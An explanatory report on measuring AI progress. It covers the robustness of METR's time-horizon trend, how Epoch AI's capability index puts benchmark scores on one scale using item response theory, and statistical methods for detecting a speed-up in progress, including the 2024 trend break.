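Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that is harder to grade. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks, but they do worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on these results. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, though the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies only to largely software-related tasks with checkable answers.

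### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although people's times vary a lot. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this kind of uncertainty when calculating the horizons and doubling times, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. If all task lengths were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

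METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend depends on ratios between horizons. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. Only errors that affect early and late models differently can change the slope, and many of the errors Barry examined mainly affect recent models.

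| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% lower |
| No task longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% |

These reductions overlap, so they can't be added together. Their effect on the trend depends on the period it covers. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 138 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 30% lower, the doubling time would be 148 days, only 7% longer. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6, the same correction would lengthen the doubling time by 17%, from 97 days to 113. The long-run trend is therefore quite robust, but the recent pace, where a speed-up would show, is much less certain.

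ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks, but could not test this with the public data. If METR did, long tasks would take a typical professional longer than its figures suggest. Recent models would then have longer horizons than reported, and the true long-run doubling time would be shorter.

Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption, that a task gets harder for models by the same amount each time its length doubles. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and allowed the rate at which difficulty rises with length to vary. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold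 increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check this result, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted outcomes on those tasks. Their method did better than a version of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same curves for the strongest models. GPT-4, the starting point of the trend since 2023, is in that range. Its horizon is uncertain because minutes are a poor measure of difficulty there and because METR's revision lowered it by 35%.

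Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), better than their own improved horizons did. So METR's chart may record models' ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that difficulty may rise faster or slower with length once tasks take longer than a day, and METR's newest results are already in that range.

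### Estimating missing horizons

For models that METR hasn't tested, analysts can estimate a horizon from faster benchmarks. The usual starting point is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which correlates strongly with METR's horizons and covers many more models. For models with both measurements, analysts fit a line such as

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × ECI

Analysts then use the line to convert an untested model's index score into a horizon. Even small errors in the index matter because the horizon is on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon doubles with every 4 points on the index, for example, an error of 2 points changes the estimate by a factor of 1.4, and an error of 8 points changes it by a factor of 4. The method is least reliable for the newest models because METR has few dependable horizons above 16 hours to fit the line to.

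Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to read a converted index score as the length of real projects a model can handle, but it doesn't show that the conversion is wrong by a factor of 33. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while work inside a company often depends on context the model lacks, so a measured METR horizon could also be much longer than OpenAI's internal one. Only new METR results for the same models could show how much of the gap comes from the conversion.

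A simpler method uses release dates alone. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits METR's trend to frontier models released before a certain date and compares the trend's predictions with the horizons that METR measured later. This is a fair test of how well the old trend held up. But where METR has no later measurement, an estimate from the trend line adds no evidence, because it will agree with the trend whether or not progress has sped up. Estimates from the ECI have a milder version of this problem, since they can show a speed-up in the index but not one limited to the long tasks that METR measures.

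A quick test on METR's own tasks would be more informative than either method. If the GPT-5 results are typical, running each task once instead of six times would increase the random error from a model's runs by only about 18%. METR could then test more models for the same computing cost, although its staff would still need time to set up each model and check for cheating.

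## Putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many models that METR hasn't tested because it can use whichever benchmark scores are available for each model. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model at the same time, whereas the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages the scores. In the ECI, 40% on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than 40% on an easy one, and analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

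### From exam questions to benchmarks

The method comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed for educational testing. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a test-taker of ability *C* correctly answers a question of difficulty *D*:

P(correct) = σ(*C* − *D*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Apart from its units, the formula is the same as Arena's rating formula, with a question in place of the opponent.

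The Rasch model is useful for comparing AI models that have taken different tests, but it adds little when they have all answered the same questions. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between models' estimated abilities and their average scores on one dataset, and the two measures ranked the models identically.

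Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as a single question that a model can get partly right, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They assume that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, unless the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for it. Rounding off the corners of that line gives an S-shaped curve:

expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

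Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope *α* describes how quickly scores rise with capability. If all the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, a slightly better model can do many more of them, so the slope is steep. A mix of easy and very hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

Only the scores are known at the start. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make this sum as small as possible:

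Σ (actual score − expected score)²

The sum covers every filled cell of the model-benchmark grid, and a small penalty discourages extreme values. Each of the 179 models has a capability, and each of the 38 benchmarks has a difficulty and a slope, for a total of 255 numbers. Ho and colleagues fix two of them and estimate the other 253 from 1,324 scores, which takes a few seconds.

The calculation doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power that went into them, so Ho and colleagues didn't assume the fairly steady rise in capability that they found.

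### Shared models and two fixed points

Benchmarks can share a scale only if some of the same models have taken them. Suppose two models with known capabilities of 140 and 150 take a new benchmark and score 20% and 60%. Solving the formula for capability gives

*C* = *D* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*

where *p* is the score. The two results give two equations, whose solution is a slope of 0.18 and a difficulty of 147.7. If a third model has taken only the new benchmark and scored 80%, its capability is about 155.5.

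If a new benchmark shares only one model with the benchmarks already on the scale, that model's score gives one equation for two unknowns, the new benchmark's slope and difficulty, so many combinations of the two would fit. If they share no models, an analyst could move the new benchmark and all its models up or down the scale together without changing any predicted score.

Errors in the shared models' scores affect every estimate linked through them. If the second model had scored 57% instead of 60%, the third model's estimate would rise by more than a point, even though its own score stayed the same. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores partly for this reason. When they required less overlap, most estimates stayed similar, but more models got implausibly high or low capability estimates.

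Even a well-connected grid doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. As with Arena's ratings, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving every slope. Analysts therefore have to fix two numbers to set the scale, much as the Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling points of water.

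Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on the ECI. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so one unit on that scale is about 24 ECI points. The frontier's rise of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year. This conversion is approximate because the current ECI uses newer data and a different fit.

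The zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The same capability from two different scores

Epoch AI illustrates the formula with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
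| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Suppose one model scored 59% on WeirdML and another 72% on ARC-AGI. For the first model, ln(0.59/0.41) is 0.364, and dividing by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 puts the model 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. For the second, ln(0.72/0.28) is 0.944, and dividing by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 also gives 4.5 points. Both models are at about 149.9 on the common scale, even though their scores differ by 13 percentage points.

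The same calculation shows why scores near the top of a benchmark are weak evidence. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 51% raises the estimate by 0.2 points, while going from 97% to 98% raises it by 2 points. On WeirdML, the same steps raise it by 0.5 and 5.2 points. At 13 points a year, going from 97% to 98% on WeirdML would equal almost five months of frontier progress, and one lucky run could easily produce that gain.

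A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only for a short time. At 13 points a year, frontier models pass through the middle range of scores on ARC-AGI in about a year, while WeirdML stays useful for more than two and a half years. Measuring a long trend therefore requires either several steep benchmarks of increasing difficulty or a few shallow ones with many tasks.

### How Epoch AI calculates the index now

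Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks used in the current ECI, which covers 264 models released since 2023. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from other leaderboards, and uses developers' own figures for the remaining 14, nearly all of which are old tests such as GSM8K and MMLU.

Developers may have published only their better results. Epoch AI says its own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they report scores whatever the outcome. When Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers had and hadn't reported, estimated capability differed by only about 3 ECI points.

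Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI makes several adjustments:

- **Guessing.** A score that blind guessing would earn counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, 40% becomes 20%.
- **Faulty questions.** The best possible score counts as 100%. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers, so a score of 27% becomes 47%.
- **Settings.** If a model has results at several effort settings or from several hosts, only the highest score on each benchmark counts. This shows what the model can do at its best, but it slightly favors models that people have tested many times.

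In 2026 Epoch AI also changed its fitting method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The software normally draws 4,000 sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores, instead of looking for the single best set. A model's ECI is its average across these sets, and the published 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

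An analyst can find the probability that one model is more capable than another by counting the sets in which the first model has the higher score. If it does in 3,600 of the 4,000, the probability is 90%. This is more accurate than checking whether the two models' intervals overlap. An error in the estimated difficulty of a benchmark used to test both models shifts both scores in the same direction, so it has less effect on the gap between them.

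The new method also assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. The typical deviation from an expected score *μ* is

2*s* × √(*μ*(1 − *μ*))

where *s* is the deviation at 50%, which can differ from benchmark to benchmark. If *s* is 10 percentage points, the deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2.8 points at 98%. The curve gets flat even faster than the deviation shrinks, though. A score near 98% therefore provides only about a thirteenth as much information about capability as a score near 50%. A score near 90% provides about a third as much.

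This is why Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%. Models that qualify keep their other scores too. The rule prevents very uncertain estimates, but it can delay scores for the models people most want to see. A new model that scores above 90% on every old benchmark and below 10% on the hardest ones gets no ECI until someone tests it on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

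The intervals can be fairly wide even for models that qualify. Epoch AI once gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 13 points a year, this interval spans more than six months of progress.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed. The true distance between them is still uncertain, and that uncertainty affects every other model's score. If the fit underestimates the distance by 10%, a model that should score 20 points above GPT-5 scores 22 points above it. This error grows as new models score further above GPT-5.

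### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

The Progress Index that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 works similarly. Artificial Analysis' *Indexes* says the index uses item response theory to put models "released years apart" on a consistent scale.

This can preserve a trend when the benchmarks change. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and the tester then replaces it with one with a difficulty of 158. If both have a slope of 0.1, the same model scores 40% on the new benchmark. The average score would drop by 40 points, but both results imply a capability of about 154. This works only if enough models have taken both benchmarks for the tester to estimate the new one's difficulty.

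The Progress Index differs from the ECI mainly in that Artificial Analysis estimates it from its own evaluations. It shows each model's best effort setting. Using one tester's results removes many of the differences in prompts, scaffolds and hosts that affect a mixed collection like Epoch AI's. However, the index also depends on one company's choice of tests, and that company can't add results for models that developers withdrew before it tested them.

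The two indexes are a useful check on each other. If the ECI showed a jump and the Progress Index didn't, the cause might be a change in Epoch AI's outside sources. But the indexes aren't fully independent. Both companies use some version of Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, so a flaw in one of these benchmarks could affect both indexes.

### How well one number predicts the scores

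To test their method, Ho and colleagues repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in the hidden scores (*R*² = 0.864), with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

Part of that success is easy to achieve, because anyone who knows that GSM8K is easy and FrontierMath is hard can roughly predict many scores. Predicting the differences between models on the same benchmark is harder. The fit explained an average of 71% of those differences on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40.

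The estimates also predict METR's time horizons, which Ho and colleagues didn't use in the original fit. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the others. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (*R*² = 0.85). A similar line based on GPQA Diamond alone had an *R*² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 0.62. FrontierMath did better, at 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

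Their line is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

The next table applies it to five models and compares the results with METR's estimates before and after the revision of January 2026.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the line | METR, old tasks | METR, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 57 |
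| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 119 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The line is within a factor of about 1.5 of every METR estimate, over a range in which horizons grew more than 25-fold. Some of the five models were probably used to fit the line, so this isn't an independent test. A factor of 1.5 is also large compared with the differences between rival models. We can use the line to tell that a model's horizon is closer to two hours than to ten minutes, but not which of two leading models has the longer horizon.

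Correlations like this look stronger when the data span many years. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will be correlated. Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so part of any future correlation between the ECI and time horizons will be automatic.

### One number or several

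Benchmark results give considerable support to the idea of one scale, although people often object that no single number can describe what a model can do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The exceptions follow a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models identify places from pictures, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

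Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in models' benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much as possible of the variation between models. The first sum gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and explained about half of the variation. The second explained barely more than chance would produce. It was high for models that were good at operating software over many steps but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

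Why the general pattern exists matters more than exactly how much the pattern explains. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world we couldn't infer much from a high index value about how well a model would do work that developers hadn't trained it for. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

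An obvious solution is to give each model several abilities. With four, the formula becomes

expected score = σ(*a*₁*C*₁ + *a*₂*C*₂ + *a*₃*C*₃ + *a*₄*C*₄ − *d*)

where each weight *a* describes how much the benchmark depends on that ability. This can describe differences that one number can't. Most people, for example, find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models do better on the science.

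The difficulty is again a lack of data. For the grid that Ho and colleagues used, a four-ability version would require estimating 906 numbers from 1,324 scores, compared with 253 for the simple version. When analysts built a four-axis version of the ECI, repeated runs produced different axes. The axes became consistent only after the analysts added assumptions, including that a new release usually improves on the previous model in its family. That assumption makes the index less useful for testing whether models have improved.

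Epoch AI offers separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity as a simpler alternative. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160. A model needs scores between 5% and 95% on only two benchmarks in a field to receive a value, so these indexes will usually be less certain than the general one.

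Results for individual questions would help more. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* uses them to find out which capabilities a benchmark actually measures. Under the current method, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering each as a separate benchmark doubles its influence on the result without adding any data. Using results for individual questions would also fix this problem.

Some properties of models clearly need their own scales because a capability index isn't meant to measure them. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context.

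### New benchmarks and revised values

The ECI is least certain on the newest and hardest benchmarks, where people most want to use it, because most scores on them are close to zero. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on one of these benchmarks. If the slope is 0.21, the benchmark's difficulty is about 169, but if the slope is 0.08, it is about 199. We can't tell from this score alone which slope is right, so models might reach 50% after a year and a half of progress or after almost four years.

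New results can change old estimates. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a model's ECI value can shift even when nobody has tested it again. The set of benchmarks also keeps growing. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch AI had begun tracking 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the ECI.

Fixing the scores of two models makes some of these revisions look strange. Suppose new results show that GPT-5 is one point more capable than people thought, compared with every other model. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the change shows up in the scores of models that aren't fixed. The distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which would have grown to 21 points, is scaled back to 20, and all other distances shrink in proportion. A model that was at 170 falls to about 168, although its benchmark scores haven't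 changed.

Revisions are not a flaw in themselves, since economists also revise growth figures when they get better data. But all the values in a trend should come from the same version, as with Arena's ratings and METR's horizons. Epoch AI could make revisions easier to spot by publishing past versions alongside the current one.

The overall rate of progress seems to depend less on the choice of benchmarks than individual values do. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some of the benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when they used all of them. In 95 of the 100 fits, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64. But randomly dropping benchmarks can't reveal a bias that most of them share, such as the emphasis on mathematics and reasoning.

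### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the scores can't establish this. The scores show fairly well which of two models is more capable, but the size of the gap depends on the curve analysts choose.

Ho and colleagues' results support the critics. They also tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, which predicted hidden scores about as well as the S-shaped curve (*R*² of 0.868 and 0.864). But the same rise in score implies a different gain in capability under each. Going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as large a gain as going from 50% to 60% on the S-shaped curve, and the same gain on the straight line.

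When many benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, most models have some scores near the middle, where the two curves are similar, so the choice of curve matters less. It matters more at the frontier, where models have few scores in that range.

A stable ranking of models doesn't guarantee a reliable rate of change, because the rate also depends on the distances between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used item response theory to estimate the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, and found that the price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it did change the distances between models, which changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, or two-thirds of the original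 figure.

Some critics would rather measure progress in units that mean something outside a test, such as hours of work or money. But the same progress can look steady in one unit and explosive in another. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would lengthen a one-hour horizon by about 7 hours, and a second gain of 15 points would add about 56 more. Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

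Another approach defines a scale's levels by what tasks demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 rubrics to rate each question on scales that don't saturate, then builds ability profiles for 15 language models. The levels keep their meaning when new models appear because they don't depend on how models score. But nobody has shown that going from level 2 to level 3 is as large a gain as going from level 4 to level 5.

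Stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others doesn't change which model is ahead, or when one developer passed a level that another had reached earlier. But it can bend a straight trend into a gentle curve, so a gentle curve on an ECI chart is weak evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale. If the index rises by 7 points a year and then suddenly starts rising by 14, any smooth stretching of the scale multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the second is still twice the first. But the break can be misleading if the benchmarks change at the same time. If testers introduce many new coding benchmarks just as developers release models that are especially good at coding, the index can show a sharp break even though progress in other fields has continued at the old pace.

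## How soon a speed-up can be detected

If the pace of AI progress doubled tomorrow, the first few results would look like ordinary luck. Analysts need results from several new frontier models to tell a faster trend from one or two unusually good releases. How long that takes depends on how noisy the scores are, how often better models appear, and how many false alarms analysts will accept.

### Two lines and a joint

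The usual way to look for a trend break is to fit two straight lines that meet at a joint:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *y* is the capability index, *t* is the date and *τ* is the date of the joint. The slope is *b* before the joint and *b* + *c* after it, so the pace changes by a factor of (*b* + *c*)/*b*. Nobody knows *τ* in advance, so a computer tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

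Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if the pace never changed, because the second line can tilt toward whichever models happened to do well. Analysts need a rule for when the change in slope is large enough to count as a speed-up. Ho and colleagues declare a speed-up when the ratio of the two slopes exceeds a threshold. Epoch AI compares the two-line fit with a single line using AIC and BIC, two statistical measures that penalize a formula for each extra number that has to be estimated.

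The method works worst at the end of a series. When Epoch AI analyzed the ECI, it tried 5,000 dates for the joint but left out the earliest and latest parts of the period. This is sensible, because the second slope would be mostly luck with only one or two models after the joint. But it also means the analysis can't find a speed-up that began in the last few months, which is what someone monitoring AI progress would most want to know about.

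### Detection times in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they knew when the speed-up happened. In their example, 60 models and three benchmarks appear each year for ten years. Capability and benchmark difficulty rise at the same steady rate until 2027, when capability starts rising faster. The researchers score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores below 5% or above 95%. They then estimate capabilities from the remaining scores and look for a point where the growth rate changes, without using the true values. They also tried between 40 and 120 models a year and between two and ten new benchmarks a year.

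At moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long.

The formula for the error of a slope explains this result. When scores arrive at a steady rate, a longer wait adds both more scores and a longer period, so the error falls with the waiting time to the power of 3/2. The time needed to detect a given change is then proportional to

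*s*^(2/3) / *r*^(1/3)

where *s* is the noise in each score and *r* is the number of frontier models tested per year. An eightfold increase in noise should make detection take 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long, very close to the simulated 4.1. The number of models matters much less. Going from 40 to 120 models a year shortens the wait by only 31%, and halving it takes eight times as many models. Once testers cover the frontier fairly well, they gain more from reducing the noise in each score than from adding models.

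In the simulations, a fourfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a twofold one, although the formula implies it should take about half as long. Ho and colleagues found this surprising, and the detection times may partly depend on the rule they used to declare a speed-up.

Two to three months is probably too optimistic for real data. All the simulated models lie close to the trend, so almost any of them can help locate the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, only 17 of 149 models set a record over four years, or about one every three months. Those 17 were also typically about 2.9 ECI points off the fitted lines, while the noise in the simulated example is equivalent to only about 1.2 points.

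The table uses these real figures to show how clearly a speed-up would stand out. The first case is close to what Epoch AI found for 2024, and the second doubles the more recent pace.

| Time since the break | New records | From 8.3 to 15.5 points a year | From 14 to 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.6 standard errors | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 9 months | 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
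| 12 months | 4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

At the common threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the first speed-up would take about nine months to detect and the second about six. These figures assume that the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the break, so detection would normally take longer. But recent models have less noisy scores than the early ones in Epoch AI's data, which would shorten the wait. Publication delays add to the wait, because a new model gets no ECI until it has enough useful benchmark scores.

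### What a false-alarm rate of 38% means

Ho and colleagues also ran their method on simulated data with no speed-up. On average, it falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

Someone who checks the index every month has twelve chances a year of getting a false alarm. If each check had an independent 38% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 99.7%. Successive checks share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but it is at least 38%.

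An alarm is more credible if a speed-up was already likely. The next table assumes that the method detects every speed-up.

| Chance of a speed-up before the alarm | After an alarm, with 14% false alarms | With 38% | With 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 12% | 9% |
| 10% | 44% | 23% | 17% |
| 50% | 88% | 72% | 65% |

A person who thought a speed-up had a 10% chance should therefore still consider it unlikely after an average alarm. A second alarm a month later adds little evidence if no important model has come out in between. If the method does catch nearly every doubling within three months, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence than an alarm, because it makes a doubling more than three months old very unlikely.

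Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation. They also suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that is checked repeatedly. The simplest approach is to require stronger evidence at each check. An analyst could raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.9 standard errors to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over twelve monthly checks. By the formula above, detection would then take about 29% longer, which seems reasonable.

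All of this assumes a single sudden break. Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more continuous, and that detecting it would need methods designed for that. A gradual speed-up would probably take longer to notice, because it would differ less from the old trend at first.

### The break of 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in spring 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was below their threshold of 2, so their rule would not have raised an alarm.

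A threshold of 2 is a poor choice for detecting a doubling. If the pace exactly doubles, random error puts the measured ratio below 2 about half the time, no matter how many models testers add. A threshold of 1.5 would catch more real doublings but also cause more false alarms.

The data ran until November 2025, about 19 months after the break. Analysts had much less data at the time. METR had also suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to support this, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

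Epoch AI's later analysis of the ECI went back to December 2021 and found nearly the same thing. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, and the slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. By resampling the data, Epoch AI estimated that the pace increased by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 and that the break came between March 2023 and August 2024 (90% intervals). So the pace very likely increased, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

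The data favored two lines over one by a factor of 13.5 under AIC and 5.7 under BIC. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence for two lines, because the date where the lines meet counts as only one extra parameter even though the computer searched thousands of dates to find it. Epoch AI also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve in this analysis.

The individual records show why the size of the break is so uncertain.

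| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

The record rose by 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then by 15 points in the next eight. If GPT-4's true value was 120, which is well within its interval, progress in that first year was about five times as fast as it looks, and the later speed-up was smaller. The most important evidence about the earlier pace comes from a few models with sparse results, and testers can no longer run some of those models.

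In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so we can't tell from these data whether progress sped up once or keeps speeding up.

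### Reasoning models, new benchmarks and more effort

Reasoning models are the most common explanation for the break, but the fitted date seems too early for it. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the fitted break. This is probably because the two fitted lines have to meet. If progress jumps and then continues at a faster pace, the best-fitting second line has to start before the jump. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a jump of 3 points would move the fitted break back by about five months, from September to April.

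The LessWrong user nostalgebraist argues in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's reasoning models, which took over the frontier, while Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025. Epoch AI's data up to November 2025 support the claim about OpenAI.

| Developer | Before | Points a year | After | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
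| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.5 |

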